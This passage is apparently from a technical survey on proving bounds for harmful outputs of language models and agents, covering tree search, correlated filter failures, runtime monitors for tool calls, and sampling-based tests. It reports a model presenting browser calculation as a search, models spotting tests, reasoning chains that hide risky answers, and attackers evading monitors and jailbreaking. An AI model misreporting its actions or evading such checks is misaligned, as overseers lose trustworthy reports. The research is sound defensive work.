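On the code task, each tenfold reduction in the tolerance lowered the unresolved mass by a little under 40% and took about five times as many forward passes. If this trend continued, getting from 0.153 to 10⁻⁶ would take another 25 reductions and about 10²² forward passes for a single prompt. Extrapolating from three points is crude, but even a billionth of that number would be impractical. The cut-offs would also have to be removed, since the probability they excluded averaged about 0.02 on both of the longer tasks.

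Sampling settings make a bigger difference. The main experiments used temperature 1 and excluded no tokens. At temperature 0.7, with nucleus sampling at 0.8 and at most 20 tokens per step, the unresolved mass for Qwen3-4B fell to 0.011 on code and 0.036 on toxicity. Only 9 and 21 of the 300 prompts stayed open, and the search needed about 300 passes. A developer who controls the settings should therefore verify the policy that users will get, but anyone can choose other settings for a model with downloadable weights. Even an unresolved mass of 0.011 is about 10,000 times too large for a target of 10⁻⁶.

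The bounds also assume that a response is complete when it reaches the token limit, so a limit of 32 excludes harm that would have first appeared in the fortieth word. They further assume that the computed probabilities are exact, but these vary slightly from run to run. When the experimenters repeated an identical run on Qwen3-4B, between 3 and 6 of the 300 labels changed. This variation hardly matters at a threshold of 10%, but a proof at 10⁻⁶ would have to account for rounding errors in the forward passes.

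### Many prompts and chains of reasoning

To cover more than one prompt, *BEAVER* runs the search on 300 prompts for each task, drawn at random from a larger collection. The collection for the privacy task contains 10,000 prompts, made by pairing each of 50 requests with 200 adversarial system prompts. The search labels each sampled prompt, and the number labelled risky is used to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the proportion of risky prompts in the whole collection.

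With 95% confidence, for every model, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky. On the code task, the lower bound is at least 27% for every model and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. On toxicity, the bound ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. The prompts come from a set of templates, so the percentages apply to those templates, not to everything an attacker might write.

These certificates give only a lower bound on the share of risky prompts, because they count open prompts as not risky. An upper bound would have to count every prompt without a proof of safety as risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, 158 of the 300 prompts have no such proof, so the upper bound would be more than half, although the search proved only 54 prompts risky.

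Reasoning models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the chain is usually too long to search. *BEAVER* therefore samples chains and searches only the answers that could follow each one. Its experiment tested whether a harmless chain can lead to a risky answer, which matters because people often judge a model by reading its reasoning. It used two models, with 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task.

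On toxicity, the answer usually matched the chain, but 5.8% of one model's chains that ended in a decision to refuse, and 3.0% of the other's, still led to a provably risky answer. On the code task, the same was true of 22% and 49% of the chains whose draft code passed the oracle. In the cases that the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line and the answer then included it, so the answer continued the draft rather than reversing it. This is still a good reason not to rely on reading the chain, since a draft that stops early doesn't reveal the risk.

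Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking decided to refuse in 301 chains, but the search proved the answer safe for only one of them. A refusal can be phrased in many ways, and most phrasings have probabilities below the tolerance, so the search never reaches them, even though the oracle might pass every one.

### Why longer responses are out of reach

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. At one bit per token, each token is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, and there are about 2^N typical responses of N tokens, each with a probability of roughly 2^−N. For 32 tokens, that is about 4 × 10⁹ responses, so classifying a billion of them would cover less than a quarter of the probability. For 500 tokens, which is a few paragraphs of text, there are about 2⁵⁰⁰ typical responses, or 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

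Real models can be more predictable than this. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same entropy. A branching factor of 2 corresponds to one bit per token. They found that the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant typically divides the branching factor by two to five. At the start of a response, it can fall from 12 to 1.2. The number of typical responses is the branching factor raised to the power of the length:

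| Branching factor | Bits per token | Typical responses, 32 tokens | Typical responses, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 340 | 4 × 10³⁹ |
| 2 | 1 | 4 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 12 | 3.6 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10⁵³⁹ |

The first row shows why a search of 32 tokens can succeed, but one of 500 tokens remains infeasible even for a very predictable model. For a response of 500 tokens to have only a million typical versions, the branching factor would have to be about 1.03. Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor often falls as a response gets longer, which helps somewhat. But they mostly used nucleus sampling at 0.9, which removes the unlikely tokens that an upper bound has to account for. For a target of 10⁻⁶, the search must also continue past the typical responses and through the rare ones until almost no probability is left unsearched.

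Faster hardware barely changes these limits, since at one bit per token, a thousand times more computing power extends the search by only about ten tokens. To go much further, a proof would have to bound the harm of whole branches at once, for example by showing that no continuation of a given refusal can be harmful. With a forbidden-word oracle, this would require proving a claim about every text the model could still write, which is as hard as the original problem.

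The practical alternative is to make the output short. If the software around an agent accepts only forty different commands, each a single token, and excludes all other tokens before sampling, one forward pass gives the exact probability of every command. These probabilities apply only to the text the agent has read so far, and letting the agent reason before it chooses a command would make the tree deep again.

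## Combining the error rates of several components

Most agents produce too much text to search exhaustively, so a proof usually starts from separate error rates for the model, each filter and each tool. For the filter agent, multiplying the 0.02 probability of a harmful proposal by the filter's 0.1 miss rate gave a bound of 0.002.

Suppose the office adds a second filter that also misses a tenth of harmful calls. Multiplying again gives 0.0002, but this is correct only if the second filter catches nine tenths of the harmful calls that the first one missed. Those calls may be hard for both filters. If both miss exactly the same calls, the probability stays at 0.002.

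### What the separate rates allow

Let A and B be two failures with probabilities a and b. If nothing else is known, these are the best possible limits:

| | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B (or both) | the larger of a and b | a + b − ab | a + b, or 1 if that is smaller |
| A and B | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is larger | ab | the smaller of a and b |

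George Boole worked on such limits in 1854, and they are now usually named after Maurice Fréchet. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an example in which an agent is about to send an outside service text that draws on two earlier messages. A classifier estimates the probability that each message contains company secrets, giving 0.45 for one and 0.25 for the other. A monitor that compares each probability with a threshold of 0.5 allows the agent to send the text. But the probability that at least one message contains secrets is 0.5875 if the two are independent, and it can be as high as 0.70.

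A probability of 0.70 is possible if one random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, determines whether each message contains secrets. The first message contains secrets if the number is below 0.45, and the second if it is between 0.45 and 0.70. If the second message instead contains secrets when the number is below 0.25, the probability that either message does drops to 0.45. Each message's own probability is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those two probabilities can give the right answer for both. Koomullil (2026) states this as an impossibility result in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*.

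When risks are small and a single failure is enough to cause harm, as with the agent capped at 50 steps, dropping the independence assumption raises the bound by almost nothing. It raises the bound much more when one component is meant to back up another. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful calls may both miss the same 1%, whereas if they were independent, both would miss only 0.01%. Without independence, the upper bound is still 1% with ten such filters.

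### How often two agents fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how far real agents are from independence. Each agent has a contract, a list of conditions that software can check. A single breach of a hard condition, such as a transaction limit, breaks the contract. An agent may breach a soft condition if it recovers within a set number of steps. In the main experiment, one agent, which always ran Mistral Small 24B, handed its work to another in 18,000 retail and financial tasks. Ordinary code checked the hard conditions.

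| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both, if independent | Both, observed | Both, highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 37.2% |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 39.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B (another vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 36.9% |

With two copies of one model, the observed joint failure rate is almost the highest that their separate rates allow. Changing the model weakened the association significantly, but also changing the vendor made no reliable further difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore recommend choosing backups by model, not by vendor. They acknowledge that the substitute models also differ in ability, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of different blind spots. Even with Gemma, joint failures were more than twice as common as they would be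 if the models failed independently.

A handoff can cause joint failures because the second agent may receive bad input. That can't be the whole explanation, since smaller experiments with agents that did not receive each other's output also found a strong association between failures. The tasks may contribute too. They came from only six generators, and if every model fails on one kind of task, their failures will coincide. The cause doesn't matter for calculating a bound as long as the mix of tasks stays the same.

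The effect can also occur when failure rates are low. In a smaller test, the first agent ran Grok 4.5 and failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks. The second agent failed on all 33, though it would have failed on about two of them if the failures were independent. This test also involved a handoff, so the first agent may have passed its errors on to the second.

### A bound from joint measurements

If the separate rates say too little and independence is false, one can measure how often components succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues turn such measurements into a bound with a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. For m components there are 2^m patterns of success and failure, and the probability of each pattern is an unknown. The calculation has three steps:

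1. Measure how often each component succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together and, if possible, each group of three.
2. Put a Clopper–Pearson interval around every measured rate.
3. Among all pattern probabilities that fit these intervals, find the lowest probability that every component succeeds.

The result is a valid lower confidence bound however the agents' errors depend on each other, because it can fail only if one of the intervals misses its true probability. For four agents and 717 tasks, the rates for single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 0.2455 on the probability that all four succeed. Adding the rates for the four groups of three raised the bound to 0.4116. The observed rate was 0.5328.

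Counting those joint successes directly would give a 95% lower bound of about 0.50, with no linear program, so Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer the direct count whenever the whole system has run on the test tasks. The linear program is for systems whose components have run together only in smaller groups. Its size doubles with each added component, which makes it too large to solve for a fifty-component pipeline.

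Engineers often fit a standard model of dependence instead, which can produce bounds that fail far more often than their stated error rate. In one simulation, three components each succeed with probability 0.6 and each pair succeeds together with probability 0.465. The usual Gaussian model then puts the probability that all three succeed at 0.392, but under another distribution with the same single and pair rates, it is 0.330. When the data came from that second distribution, a nominal 95% lower bound from the fitted model was correct in 72 of 200 trials with 250 tasks each, and in 2 of 200 with 2,000 tasks each, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. The linear program's bound was correct in every trial.

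### A monitor that assumes the worst dependence

Solko-Breslin and colleagues, a team mainly from Google DeepMind and Google, apply the same idea to an agent while it runs. Before each tool call, their monitor calculates an upper bound on the probability that the call would break a security rule and blocks the call if the bound is too high.

In their main example, an agent removes sensitive data from file *a*, merges the result with file *b*, copies the merged file and sends the copy to an outside company. A classifier gives *a* a probability of 0.9 of being sensitive and *b* a probability of 0.2. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The policy is written in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

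```
sensitive(redacted) :- sensitive(a), redact_fail.
sensitive(merged)   :- sensitive(redacted).
sensitive(merged)   :- sensitive(b).
sensitive(copy)     :- sensitive(merged).
```

Under the two rules for the merged file, either source is enough to make it sensitive. The software builds a derivation graph with arrows from each fact to those that follow from it. If a fact depends on more than two others, the software adds intermediate facts until none depends directly on more than two.

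An exact linear program then looks for the most dangerous distribution that agrees with the three given probabilities. Its unknowns are the probabilities of the possible worlds, meaning the combinations of true and false facts. The maximum is 0.30, and this distribution reaches it:

| *a* sensitive | *b* sensitive | Redaction fails | Probability | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 0.1 | yes |
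| yes | yes | no | 0.2 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.6 | no |
| no | no | no | 0.1 | no |

Here the tool fails only when *a* is sensitive and *b* is not, so its failures never overlap with the leaks from *b*. If the two were independent, the probability of a leak would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. A monitor that blocks at 0.30 would stop the email in the first case and let it through in the second.

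The exact program has 2^n unknowns for n facts, or about a billion for 30 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore replace it with a semidefinite program that tracks only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that both facts in each pair are true. For 30 facts, that is fewer than 500 numbers. Pairs are enough to express the rules because no fact depends directly on more than two others. When a rule joins two facts with "and", the new fact's probability is the probability that both are true. When it joins them with "or", the new fact's probability is the sum of their separate probabilities minus the probability that both are true.

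The numbers must also meet a consistency condition. For any weighted sum of the facts plus any constant, counting true as 1 and false as 0, the average of the square, calculated from the single and pair probabilities, must not be negative. Every real distribution meets this condition, so the most dangerous one is among the candidates and the maximum can't fall below the true worst case. Some candidates meet it without matching any real distribution, which can push the maximum too high. The monitor may then block a harmless call, but it won't allow a call whose worst-case risk exceeds the threshold. This proof assumes the exact maximum, but numerical solvers return approximations, so a strict guarantee also needs a small margin for the solver's error.

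### Security, utility and running time

The tests used 197 recorded sequences of shell commands, 377 recorded agent runs and six problems about leaks in cryptographic software. For the first two groups, Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the error rates at random and compared each monitor's decisions with those of the exact linear program. "Security" is the share of calls the exact program would block that the monitor also blocked. "Utility" is the share of the monitor's blocks that the exact program agreed with. Neither measures real leaks or completed tasks. On the shell commands, with a threshold of 0.2, the results were:

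| Method | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Praline, an earlier tool that also allows for dependence | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| Random sampling, assuming independence | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| A separate yes-or-no threshold for each fact | 0.716 | 0.986 |

The proof guarantees the perfect security score, so the utility is more informative. It never fell below 0.98 in the main comparison, so the bound was close to the exact one, at least on small problems. For the shell commands and agent runs, the comparison left out every case with more than 12 input facts and rules, because the exact program couldn't handle them.

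The score of 0.600 overstates the harm from assuming independence, because that method also drew each error rate at random from between its lower and upper limits. A cautious monitor would use the upper limit. When the method did so in a second experiment, its security score rose to 0.958 at the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 the score was 0.830, so assuming independence still let through a substantial share of dangerous calls.

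The semidefinite program took 0.22 seconds on average for the shell commands and 0.30 for the agent runs, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline. It was slower than Praline on the cryptographic problems, taking 1.9 seconds compared with 0.33. These times are acceptable for an agent that already waits seconds for its language model to respond.

Long runs are a more serious problem. If an agent merges twenty files, each with a 5% probability of being sensitive, the worst-case bound is 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the monitor blocks the result at any threshold. If the files were independent, the probability that at least one is sensitive would be 0.64. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can rise to 1 like this. A user can tighten the bounds by telling the program that two facts are independent, or that they tend to be true together. Someone also has to write a rule for what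 each tool does to sensitive data, which is hard when agents write and run their own scripts.

### Attackers who change the error rates

Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that the attacker can influence everything the agent reads and knows both the policy and the tools' failure rates, but cannot change those rates. They suggest two possible justifications for this limit, that the tools see only trusted input or that the tools resist manipulation, but do not pursue the question further.

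There is evidence against the assumption. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) cites a benchmark in which language models had to recognize requests outside their assigned subject. They missed 12.24% of direct requests and 70.72% of requests reworded to deceive them. Spotting personal data is a different task, and a specialized detector may be harder to deceive. But a proportionally similar rise would take the redaction tool's failure rate from 0.1 to about 0.58, and the bound on the probability of a leak from 0.30 to 0.78.

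Filters that use formal checking can also miss unsafe actions. Koomullil built a filter that uses the proof checker Lean to test each file operation against written conditions. It blocked 67% of injected unsafe actions, while a list of forbidden commands blocked 28%. The Lean filter missed the other third because its conditions were incomplete. The system's bound therefore has to include the filter's miss rate.

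A safer rule is to use a measured rate only for input that no attacker can have written, and assume a tool always fails on anything else. Labels like those in the LLMbda calculus could distinguish the two kinds of input. In the example with two files, assuming that redaction always fails raises the bound to 1, so the agent could not send the file without human approval. This bound is inconvenient, but it is correct if *a* came from a stranger and nobody knows how well the tool resists attacks.

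### Contracts between layers

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids the question of independence by measuring each part under the conditions that the parts before it create. Every component has an assumption about its input and a guarantee about its output, and each guarantee supplies the next component's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues propose three such layers for agents, and illustrate them with a robot that visits residents in a care home:

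- The user layer checks the plan before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a plan to enter rooms during rest hours.
- The operational layer checks whether the present situation is one for which the robot is certified. It blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls the movements themselves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

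Write U, O and F for the events that each layer keeps its guarantee. Then

Pr(safe) = Pr(U) × Pr(O | U) × Pr(F | U and O).

This product is exact under any dependence between the layers, because each factor counts only the runs in which the earlier layers succeeded. The paper's illustrative values give 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. The layers' separate success rates would guarantee only 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77.

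The conditional rates are hard to obtain. For the two filters above, which each miss 1% of harmful calls, showing that the second also misses at most 1% of what the first lets through takes about 300 such calls without a miss, by the rule of three. Finding 300 calls that get past the first filter takes about 30,000 harmful test calls. Testing both filters together to show a joint miss rate of at most 0.01% also takes about 30,000. Assuming independence is appealing because it would cut this to a few hundred, but the joint bound would then rest on an assumption that those tests don't check.

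The position paper has no experiments, and its claim that three layers are necessary is weaker than it sounds. Bensalem and colleagues argue convincingly that permission, surroundings and movement become checkable at different times, so a check made at one time cannot cover all three. But the proof counts a single program that makes all three checks in turn as three hidden layers, so such a program could hardly be a counterexample. The third layer also does little in an agent that only handles email.

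Some of the paper's arithmetic is also wrong. One formula starts from 0.77 and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, 0.02 for each of three pairs, to get 0.83. The paper calls this a lower bound, but its own exact figure for the same inputs is 0.826. The formula actually gives an upper bound, because it counts one time too many the runs in which all three layers fail. Adding only two of the three pairs gives a valid lower bound of 0.81. The paper also gives two exact figures, 0.826 and 0.857, for the same probability, so its illustrative inputs contradict each other. These errors don't affect the chain rule, but the numbers shouldn't be used as evidence that layers improve safety.

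### Ten measured rates in one proof

The chances of error in measured rates add up, as they did for the filter agent's two rates. If a proof uses ten rates and each is a 95% confidence bound, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 10 × 5% = 50%, so the final bound has a guaranteed confidence of only 50%. If the tests are independent, the confidence is about 60%, since 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

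The remedy is to divide the permitted error among the rates. For 95% overall, each of the ten can have an error of 0.5%, which means 99.5% confidence. Suppose harm occurs if any of ten components fails, and the total risk must be at most 1%. Each component then needs a bound of 0.001, and the formula for tests without failures gives:

| Confidence for each component | Clean trials for each | Clean trials in total | Guaranteed confidence overall |
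|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,995 | 29,950 | 50% |
| 99.5% | 5,296 | 52,960 | 95% |

The stricter level takes only 77% more trials, because the number of trials grows logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. The components need not have equal shares of the error, and one that is expensive to test can have a larger share. Bhardwaj and colleagues divide a 5% error rate among the two ends of every interval in their linear program. With 14 measured rates, there are 28 ends, and each gets about 0.18%. An extra measurement therefore widens all the other intervals slightly, and can lower the bound if it adds little information.

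Testing the ten components as one system would take 299 clean runs to show a risk below 1% with 95% confidence. Testing them separately would take more, because a failure in any one component is enough to cause harm. Separate tests need fewer runs when one component catches another's errors. For the filter agent, 183 clean proposals and 36 caught calls gave a bound of 0.002 with 95% confidence, while whole-system tests would need about 1,500 clean runs for the same bound. This reduction depends on the 36 test calls being as hard to catch as the agent's own.

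Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson bounds for tool failure rates but don't carry the confidence level through to the monitor's result. If all three rates in the file example were 95% bounds, the figure of 0.30 would hold with at least 85% confidence. The same measured rates enter every decision, so if the redaction tool's rate is too low, it is too low each time the agent redacts a file. The monitor could therefore use a wrong bound in more than 15% of its decisions.

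## Bounds from samples compared with proofs

The measured rates in these proofs come from tests, and it is often simpler to test the whole system instead of proving a bound. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below δ takes about 3/δ independent trials without a failure. For δ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 3 million trials, which is feasible for short chatbot answers but hardly so for an agent that spends an hour on each task.

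A system is likely to pass such a test only if it is considerably safer than its target. If its true probability of failure is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of completing all 3 million trials without a failure. If the probability is a tenth of the target, the chance is 74%. A developer who expects an occasional failure can plan a longer test that allows for one failure, which takes about 4.7 million trials.

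### Making the trials resemble deployment

The bound holds in deployment only if the trials match deployment in everything that affects the outcome. For a chatbot, that includes the prompts, the earlier turns of the conversation, the tools, the sampling settings and the surrounding software. The model also must not change its behavior because it detects a test.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how accurately OpenAI can forecast a model's rates of misbehavior before release. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed the last response and had the new model write a new one. A grading model then checked the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze their forecasts before looking at the rates in real use. Across several GPT-5 releases, the forecasts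 were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. A confidence bound would not have prevented the mistake. For example, five cases in 300,000 simulated responses would give the predicted rate, with an upper bound of 3.5 per 100,000, which is a tenth of the real rate.

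Most of the largest forecast errors came from differences between the simulation software and the production software, rather than from changes in what users ask. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Over all 20 categories, the forecasts were not clearly more accurate than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, but they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

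Using old conversations also mostly solves the problem of models recognizing tests. A bound from recognizable tests needs the extra assumption that the model behaves no better when it recognizes one. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each traditional evaluation, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

### Attackers, patches and early stopping

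When a model refuses a request, an attacker rewrites it and tries again. The next prompt then depends on the model's last response, so a test on prompts drawn in advance doesn't cover it. Testers can run an attack strategy as part of each trial, but the bound then applies to that strategy and not to more effective ones.

Repeated testing can invalidate the bound. Suppose a developer tests a version, finds a failure, patches it and tests again with fresh prompts until a version passes. If ten versions all have a failure probability equal to the target, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The developer can correct for this by dividing the permitted error among the ten tests, as with ten measured rates in one proof. Reusing the old prompts is worse because the developer has patched exactly those failures, so passing them again is weak evidence about other prompts.

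Stopping early can mislead too. Nazeri and colleagues plot a Clopper–Pearson interval as samples come in, and it jumps abruptly when harmful responses appear. A tester who watches the plot can stop when the interval makes the policy look safer than it is.

The test that allows no failures doesn't have this problem, for the same reason that a supermartingale can bound an endless run. The tester starts with the number 1, divides it by 1 − δ after each clean trial, and sets it to 0 after a failure. If the true failure probability is δ or more, the expected next value never exceeds the present one, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Reaching 20 takes about 3/δ clean trials. After a failure the number stays at 0, so the tester can't restart the count.

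### Importance sampling

When failures are rare, nearly all of the 3 million trials end without one. Importance sampling draws responses from a substitute policy that fails more often. To correct for the difference, it weights each harmful response by its probability under the real policy divided by its probability under the substitute.

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a request:

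| Response | Real policy | Substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.5 | not needed, since the harm score is 0 |
| Harmful instructions in English | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Harmful instructions as code | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 |

The true probability of harm is 0.001. About 50 of 100 responses from the substitute are harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.001, with a typical error of 10%. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 responses to be equally accurate.

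In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build such substitutes from the model under test. They find a direction in its internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it to make refusals less likely. To keep the substitute close to the original, they mix the two models' token probabilities and switch to the original after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the questions to search for the combination that should give the least noisy estimates.

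The test set was StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful questions, with no attempt to trick the model. A trained classifier served as the oracle. Ordinary sampling alone showed how much a single answer can hide:

| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% of questions | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
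| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For most questions, 1,000 responses from the substitute gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the real model. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and about 500 samples for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

This comparison leaves out every question for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, which is 82% of the questions for Olmo. The ordinary estimates are also noisy. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, and one harmful answer gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The agreement therefore supports estimates down to about 10⁻⁴, but not much smaller ones, such as the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

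Rewording that question raised Phi-4's estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻³, more than eight orders of magnitude higher. The new wording was the worst of 25 paraphrases by another model, Grok-3, none of them written as attacks. In a sample of 100 questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original questions and 61% of their worst paraphrases. Rewording a question evidently makes a harmful answer more likely than repetition alone does.

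### Why an accurate estimate is not a bound

The example could instead use a substitute that hardly ever writes code. If this substitute gives harmful instructions in English with probability 0.4999 and as code with probability 0.0001, the weights become 0.0004 for English and 8 for code.

In 99 out of 100 batches of 100 responses, no harmful code appears. The estimate is then about 0.0002, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent error of only 10%. In the remaining batch, one piece of harmful code adds 8/100 = 0.08, so the estimate is about 80 times the true value. The estimate is "unbiased", meaning that its average over all batches is exactly right. But a user has only one batch, and a typical batch contains no sign that its estimate is too low.

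The mathematics requires that the substitute can produce every response the real model can. Mixing in the real model's token probabilities guarantees this, but the example also met the requirement. The substitute there could write harmful code, although too rarely for any to appear in the samples.

An upper bound requires a limit on the weight of every harmful response, including those nobody has seen. With the first substitute, no weight exceeds 0.002, so the real probability of harm is at most 0.002 times the substitute's. If 50 of 100 sampled responses are harmful, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the substitute's probability is 0.586, which gives a bound of about 0.0012 on the real one. For a language model, proving such a limit means reasoning about all possible responses, which sampling was meant to avoid. Drawing half of the responses from the real model limits every weight to 2 without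 such a proof, but the resulting bound is roughly what those real draws would give alone.

A lower bound is easier to get than an upper bound. Adding up the real model's exact probabilities for the distinct harmful responses found gives a sound lower bound, as in a tree search.

### Rare prompts and black-box models

Importance sampling also works on prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which inputs tend to cause errors and samples them more often. For models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, its estimates have a relative standard error of about 1%. Plain testing would need 10 to 100 million inputs to reach that precision.

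*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses only a model's responses. Its tool, RareTrap, first needs a precise distribution over prompts. To define one, it draws 200 random numbers, converts them into 40 points in the space where a small surrogate model represents tokens, and takes the nearest token to each point. The resulting prompt is a string of tokens rather than an ordinary question.

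RareTrap then works in levels. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens:

1. The tool tried 1,000 random prompts. A tenth of them produced at least 878 tokens.
2. Starting from that tenth, it made small random changes to generate 900 more prompts, keeping only changes that stayed above 878 tokens. A tenth of this new set produced at least 1,719 tokens.
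3. The next level raised the threshold to 8,118 tokens.
4. In the final set, about a third of the prompts produced 20,000 tokens or more.

After 3,700 responses, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, the estimate was 0.013. Across ten open-weight models with the same surrogate, it ranged from 0.0013 for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning, which exceeded the limit on all 200 prompts. In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average of five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval.

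These figures concern long and repetitive responses, which waste money but are mostly harmless. Using a different surrogate changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating any of the estimates as rates in real use.

The method also needs failures that vary in severity, because it finds the worst prompts by starting from moderately bad ones. If a model misbehaved only after a secret phrase, the method would have no moderately bad prompts to start from. As with importance sampling, the estimate could then be far too low with no sign that it was wrong.

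### Certificates for whole conversations

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) presents C3LLM, a framework that gives confidence bounds for multi-turn conversations. Each of its 68 main scenarios has a harmful goal involving cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons. Language models write 100 milder questions around the goal, for instance about a historical figure connected with it. C3LLM links two questions if they are similar in meaning but not near-duplicates.

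A conversation is a random sequence of these questions without repeats. Wang and colleagues draw it in four ways. The first picks questions at random and puts a known jailbreak text before some of them. The second and third follow the links, one to any final question and the other to a final question close to the goal. The fourth imitates an attacker and tends to move closer to the goal when the model answers and further away when the model refuses.

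For each scenario and each way of drawing, they sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the responses, and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a catastrophic one. These are the medians for cybercrime:

| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Imitated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0 to 0.07 | 0 to 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
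| gpt-oss-120b | 0.09 to 0.31 | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.37 to 0.66 | 0.39 to 0.68 |
| Mistral Large | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 0.54 to 0.81 |

The lower bounds are high enough to show a serious problem in several of these models, all from 2024 and 2025. The upper bounds are much less informative, because a model that causes no harm in 50 conversations still has an upper bound of 0.07, and only a test with more conversations could lower it. Up to 5% of the 272 intervals for each model, or about 14, could also be wrong by chance.

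The bound remains valid even though the attacker adapts, because the random process includes the attacker. It covers only an attacker who follows exactly these rules with these 100 questions, and a more imaginative person may well do better.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) aim to use a small test to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment. A test may contain no failures, but each prompt still has some probability of producing a bad output. The highest of these probabilities tend to grow in a regular pattern as the number of prompts increases.

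Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size. If it shrinks to two thirds again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a probability of 10^−2.67, or 0.002, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.017. The actual method fits a straight line to the ten highest test results on the scale −log(−log p), where this pattern is linear. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

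Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. These forecasts are therefore estimates rather than 95% confidence bounds, which may be too low at most 5% of the time. Most of them also concern the probability that the model outputs one fixed harmful sentence, which a forward pass gives exactly, rather than the probability of harmful answers in general.

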